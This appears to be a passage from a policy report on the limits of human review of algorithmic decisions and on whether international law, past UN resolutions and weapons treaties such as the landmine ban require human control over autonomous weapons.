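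*Man and machine (2026)*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, suggests that overriding an algorithm can go wrong because judges give too much weight to vivid details that predict little. One model trained only to imitate judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, apparently because it applied their standards more consistently. But the review also found that people sometimes perform as well as algorithms, so its findings don't show that courts should hand the decision to an algorithm. A judge may also know something that the score leaves out, such as that the defendant is a child's only carer, though Green's evidence suggests that judges don't reliably use their discretion for such cases.

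EU law requires human review partly to prevent discrimination, and a European Commission experiment tested whether it does. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

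The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because some participants overrode it to favour their compatriots. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, so they had an incentive to follow a biased but accurate system. Real lenders and employers have the same incentive, and in interviews participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness.

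Green also objects that when a policy requires an official to give final approval, it can shift blame to that official from the agency that bought a bad system. If the Pentagon punished only the officer who approved the target in Minab, it would spare whoever let the intelligence go out of date and whoever decided there was no time to check it.

### What makes human review work

Human review sometimes improves decisions. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed difficult cases with help from an AI. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses but usually caught them, and the doctors using AI made fewer errors overall. They could also question the AI, which corrected its fabrications when asked about them. The research group NERDS reported that recruiters on a Danish recruitment site produced candidate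 lists that were fairer to women than the AI's, and that people and AI together produced the fairest lists. Recruiters who deliberated more also produced fairer lists.

The cardiologists knew the subject and could check the AI's claims against the patient's records, but an officer who sees only Maven's summary of a target can't make an equivalent check. Kahn and colleagues likewise cite research that found the best designs make people verify the output independently.

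Explaining how the machine reached its answer is a less reliable remedy. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong answers more. A newer experiment on simulated parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making (2026)*, had a more hopeful result for explanations specifically about fairness. The West Point cadets also made good use of simple information about testing. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was still in training (4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

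The reviewer's organisation matters too. In 2003 two American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe software errors made worse by an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, the system on the *Vincennes*, and treats both the operators' psychology and each service's habits as part of the explanation.

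Green would therefore require agencies to prove that human review works before they adopt an algorithm, and let the public approve or reject their case. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends clear rules on when to override AI, continuous monitoring of results, and data for reviewers on their own performance and biases.

An army could test how well its officers review proposed targets. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice them. A targeting headquarters could do the same with false targets, such as a school that an old file lists as a barracks, and record how many its officers reject. It could then publish the percentage rejected without revealing any real targets.

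## Whether repeated declarations create a legal duty

No treaty requires a person to approve an attack, and most of the texts in which governments endorse human control are soft law. But customary international law generally binds even states that never agreed to it in writing. If human control over weapons had become a customary rule, Russia's veto in Geneva would matter much less.

### Practice and belief

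The usual guide to identifying such rules is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under these conclusions, a customary rule needs both a general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits the practice. Lawyers have to find evidence of each separately. For example, governments often roll out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, but none thinks the law requires it, so the practice does not create a legal rule. A belief that something ought to be law, with no practice behind it, is "mere aspiration" and does not create one either.

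To create a legal duty, state practice must be widespread, representative and nearly uniform, but it doesn't have to include every state or last for a fixed time. A government's conduct is better evidence that it believes it is legally bound when the conduct goes against its interests than when it serves them. By this standard, the nuclear powers' promises about launch decisions are weak evidence.

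If a government accused of breaking a rule denies it or claims an exception, its response tends to confirm that the rule exists, even if the breach occurred. The Israeli army, for example, responded to the reports about Lavender by saying that its analysts must check each target. It did not argue that software may lawfully decide. Its response is some evidence of a shared legal belief, but the belief may only be that attackers must verify their targets, which the law of armed conflict already requires.

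### What UN resolutions can prove

A General Assembly resolution can't create a customary rule by itself. It can be evidence of what states believe the law to be, and the International Law Commission recommends looking at the resolution's exact words, the size of the majority, and what governments said when they voted.

The leading example is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons (1996). The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of these weapons. States that thought it never does cited a long series of resolutions, beginning in 1961, that declared their use illegal. They also pointed out that nobody had used one since 1945. Other states answered that the circumstances that might justify using one had fortunately not arisen.

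By eleven votes to three, the court held that neither treaties nor custom contained a comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such. It said that states were "profoundly divided" on whether half a century without nuclear attacks reflected a belief that such attacks were illegal. Several of the resolutions had also passed with many votes against and abstentions, so they showed "deep concern" but not a shared view of the law.

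Judged by votes alone, the December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons seems to support a legal duty much more strongly than the 1961 resolution did. It received votes in favour from 93% of the states that took part. The 1961 resolution passed by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, which is 54% support.

The wording is a bigger obstacle. In its nuclear resolutions the Assembly declared that using the weapons was illegal, but in the operative paragraphs on autonomous weapons it has requested a report, then consultations, then negotiations. In 1996 the court treated the Assembly's yearly requests for a convention against nuclear weapons as a sign that many states wanted a ban, not that they already had one. On autonomous weapons, 163 governments have asked for negotiations on an instrument whose content and legal force remain open. Although governments sometimes write existing customary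 rules into treaties, it is hard to argue that all 163 believe a specific rule already binds them.

A better candidate is the sentence in the expert group's September report affirming that human control and judgment are necessary for complying with the law. No state blocked it, but Türkiye said at the time that accepting it did not mean acknowledging a settled customary rule. The commission treats such statements as evidence against a rule's acceptance as law.

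Even without Türkiye's statement, that sentence would support only a limited duty. The rules it refers to, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, already bind every state, and the International Court of Justice called the fundamental ones "intransgressible". If an army can't obey them without human judgment, it must use human judgment. A commander who launched our munition beside a busy motorway, with little idea what it would hit, could therefore break existing law, while one who launched it over an empty desert might not. Customary law thus already requires some human control indirectly, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

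Military practice also counts against a rule that a person must approve every attack. Warships have carried guns that can automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles since around 1980, and governments have not generally protested. There is much less practice with autonomous weapons that target people. That might show restraint, or the technology may not have been ready. The court faced the same difficulty in interpreting why states had not used nuclear weapons since 1945.

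### Whose practice counts most

Only five states voted against the October 2026 resolution, but they included the United States, Russia and Israel. Whether these three important military powers can prevent a customary rule depends partly on whether they count as states "whose interests are specially affected". The International Court of Justice said in a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed that the practice behind a new rule must include the practice of such states.

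American officials have interpreted "specially affected states" to favour countries with a lot of military experience. Bellinger and Haynes (2007), who were the State Department's legal adviser and the Pentagon's general counsel, criticised a Red Cross study of customary law in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross*. They objected that the study gave similar weight to states that had fought often and states that had hardly fought at all, and argued that the term means states with a "distinctive history of participation" in war. They also wanted more attention to what armies do in combat and less to military manuals and UN resolutions, which governments may support for reasons unrelated to law.

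This argument rests on a reasonable idea. A landlocked country's views on fishing limits are weak evidence of how fishing states behave, and a country with no advanced weapons gives up nothing by promising not to use them. The point about combat is also sound, whichever side it helps. But giving the most weight to the states that fight the most would let them write the law meant to restrain them.

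The International Law Commission accepts that the practice of specially affected states is indispensable, but says the term "specially affected" "should not be taken to refer to the relative power of States". In its example of foreign investment, the practice of the countries that receive the money matters as well as that of the countries that send it. By analogy, a country whose roads an autonomous weapon might search is specially affected even if it could never afford one. In *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, Heller (2018) concludes that a coherent version of the doctrine would give countries in the Global South considerable power over customary law. In *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, Sulaiman (2025) also sees the doctrine as a way to give these countries more say.

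The United States told the court that custom could not form over the nuclear powers' objection, but the 1996 opinion didn't settle the matter. Heller is not convinced that the judges were alluding to this argument when they mentioned the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". Two dissenting judges thought that nuclear weapons specially affected every state.

The broader view doesn't produce a customary rule on autonomous weapons either. It adds the likely victims to the states whose practice matters, but the states that build the weapons still count. The broader view would matter more if the United States, Russia and Israel claimed that their own use had made these weapons lawful, because the likely victims could then object with equal authority.

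Even if a rule did form, some opponents might be exempt, because the commission recognises an exception for states that object clearly, publicly and persistently while the rule is forming. Russia has a fairly good record of objecting, having opposed every resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States has been less consistent, since it voted for the first two resolutions and praised the September report. American lawyers would reply that none of those texts stated the rule.

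### The Martens clause

Some campaigners think the law already forbids machines to kill people, whatever happens in Geneva. They rely on the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Delegates there couldn't agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The clause was a compromise meant to stop anyone treating gaps in the treaty as permission. The 1977 version refers to established custom, "the principles of humanity" and public conscience.

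Campaigners argue that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty specifically covers them. They say that humanity requires compassion and respect for life, which a machine can't have, and that polls, scientists' letters and religious leaders' statements show that the public conscience rejects such weapons. On this view, a new treaty would only confirm and clarify a ban that already exists.

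Critics reply that the clause preserves other rules but doesn't create any. Britain took this position in the nuclear case, saying that anyone who thinks a weapon is illegal must still identify the customary rule against it. Russia went further and argued that later treaties had made the clause obsolete. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen disagreed with both in his dissent and thought the clause had legal force of its own.

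The International Court of Justice rejected the Russian view and called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". But it did not use the clause to ban nuclear weapons. The judges found that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict. They split seven to seven over whether to leave open an extreme case in which a state's survival was at stake, and the president's casting vote left it open. If humanity and public conscience were not enough to justify a complete ban on weapons that can destroy cities, they are unlikely to justify one on drones that select their own targets.

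The evidence about public conscience is also weaker than campaigners suggest, because many people change their minds when told the machine would kill fewer civilians. The clause has been more useful as an argument for new law. The preamble to the landmine treaty, for example, cites the role of public conscience in the call for a ban.

### How three weapons bans became binding

Governments have agreed new treaties on three other weapons since 1995.

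| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1995, inside the CCW | 1997, outside it | 2008, outside it |
| Main rule | No lasers designed to blind people permanently | No mines that a person sets off by approaching or touching them | No cluster munitions, except some that find their own targets |
| Military powers that stayed out | None of the five permanent members of the Security Council | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
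| Withdrawals | None | Five, in 2025 and 2026 | Lithuania, in 2025 |

The ban on blinding lasers passed under the consensus rule because armies gave up little by accepting it. Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for it since the 1980s, when few such weapons existed. The United States resisted until shortly before the conference, then adopted its own policy against the weapons. Lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling sensors remained legal, even if they sometimes blinded someone by accident. No army is known to have used the banned type widely since. It isn't clear how much the ban contributed to this, because armies had other ways to achieve the same results.

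Most autonomous weapons are harder to give up. The CCW might agree to ban a machine that nobody can stop and that rewrites its own mission, roughly as China has proposed. It would have much more trouble agreeing to ban a munition that still works when the enemy jams its radio link.

Landmines were already in wide use, but by 1996 CCW talks had produced only modest limits on them because the states that used mines most would not agree to more. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes an alliance of small and middle powers and campaign groups that deliberately avoided the UN's consensus-based talks. The treaty was signed by 122 countries in December 1997.

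The organisers were also willing to proceed without the United States. During the final negotiations in Oslo, American delegates asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the ban took effect. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. At the CCW in November 2026, the majority instead weakened its own text to keep Russia and the United States on board.

The landmine treaty is also the closest thing in the law of weapons to a binding rule on human agency, though its drafters were mainly concerned about farmers and children who stepped on mines years after a war. It bans mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after seeing who is there. Its 162 remaining parties are therefore legally barred from using one simple kind of weapon that kills people without anyone choosing them.

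The cluster munitions treaty came about in a similar way, after a CCW conference in 2006 failed to agree to start negotiations. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo the next year, and they finished a text in Dublin in May 2008. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode until someone touches them. The treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to "detect and engage a single target object", and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Some artillery shells that release two submunitions to seek out tanks qualify. Governments accepted these weapons, which find their own targets, because the weapons were less likely to kill civilians. Russia and Ronald Arkin make the same argument for autonomous weapons.

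### What the treaties changed, and who left

The landmine treaty had real effects. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. For years, even the main powers outside the treaty largely avoided using such mines.

Restraint among countries outside the treaty broke down during a major war. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine. The United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024, breaking its 32-year moratorium on exports, according to *Landmine Monitor* (2025), a research report by the campaign against mines. The United States had started sending cluster munitions in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and similar remnants of war in 2025, the most since 2020, and says that new use and production contributed.

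The treaty also lost members. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the departure of the Baltic states, Finland and Poland the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The five were only about 3% of the members, but they were all the NATO countries that share a land border with Russia except Norway, so the treaty lost most of the members with the strongest reason to want mines.

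Their departure also shows how a treaty differs from a declaration. These governments had to notify the other members, explain their reasons and wait six months before the withdrawal took effect. A government can ignore the Seoul text on military AI without taking any of these steps. A treaty member that is fighting when the six months end also stays bound until the conflict is over. Ukraine, which couldn't leave quickly for that reason, says it has "suspended" the treaty instead. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this, according to Global Rift.

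### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concluded after the November conference that states serious about rules on autonomous weapons would have to pursue them elsewhere. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told the same newsletter that the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". These states could wait for the CCW's experts to finish in 2028, but Russia and the United States could still veto a binding result.

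One alternative is the General Assembly, where a majority can start treaty negotiations or open a finished treaty for signature. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and China joined in 2020. The Assembly also started the negotiations that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The arms-trade treaty probably attracted more of the major powers because it required them to change much less.

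Austria and its partners have used the General Assembly to build support since 2023, and many campaigners are open to negotiating there. But the 163 votes in October were for negotiations inside the CCW, so they don't show how many governments would support moving the talks. India opposes parallel talks. Japan and South Korea want the major powers to take part, and the United States and Russia oppose binding rules in any forum.

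Willing states could also negotiate a treaty on their own, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch has long cited those treaties as models. The seven states that Jurist names as leading the push for a protocol would be the obvious organisers, and several have experience. Belgium was the first country to ban both landmines and cluster munitions at home, while Austria, New Zealand and Ireland hosted rounds of the cluster munitions talks. But the seven made their proposal for the CCW, which doesn't commit them to leading a separate process.

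A treaty among willing states would bind its members and could stop their companies from supplying parts for banned weapons, but it would not quickly bind other states. The International Law Commission warns that members who follow a treaty in their dealings with each other may only be keeping their promise, so their conduct is weak evidence of customary law. The conduct of states outside the treaty would be better evidence.

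Compliance would be harder to verify than it was with mines. Observers can watch a government destroy its stockpile of mines, but a government that deletes the software that lets a drone attack without a pilot can reinstall it the next day.

The countries near Russia might be the hardest to recruit. The Baltic states and Poland abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons even before they left the landmine treaty. They might accept limits that still let them use our munition against tanks. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be harder for them to accept, because they want landmines precisely to stop infantry without a soldier on the spot.
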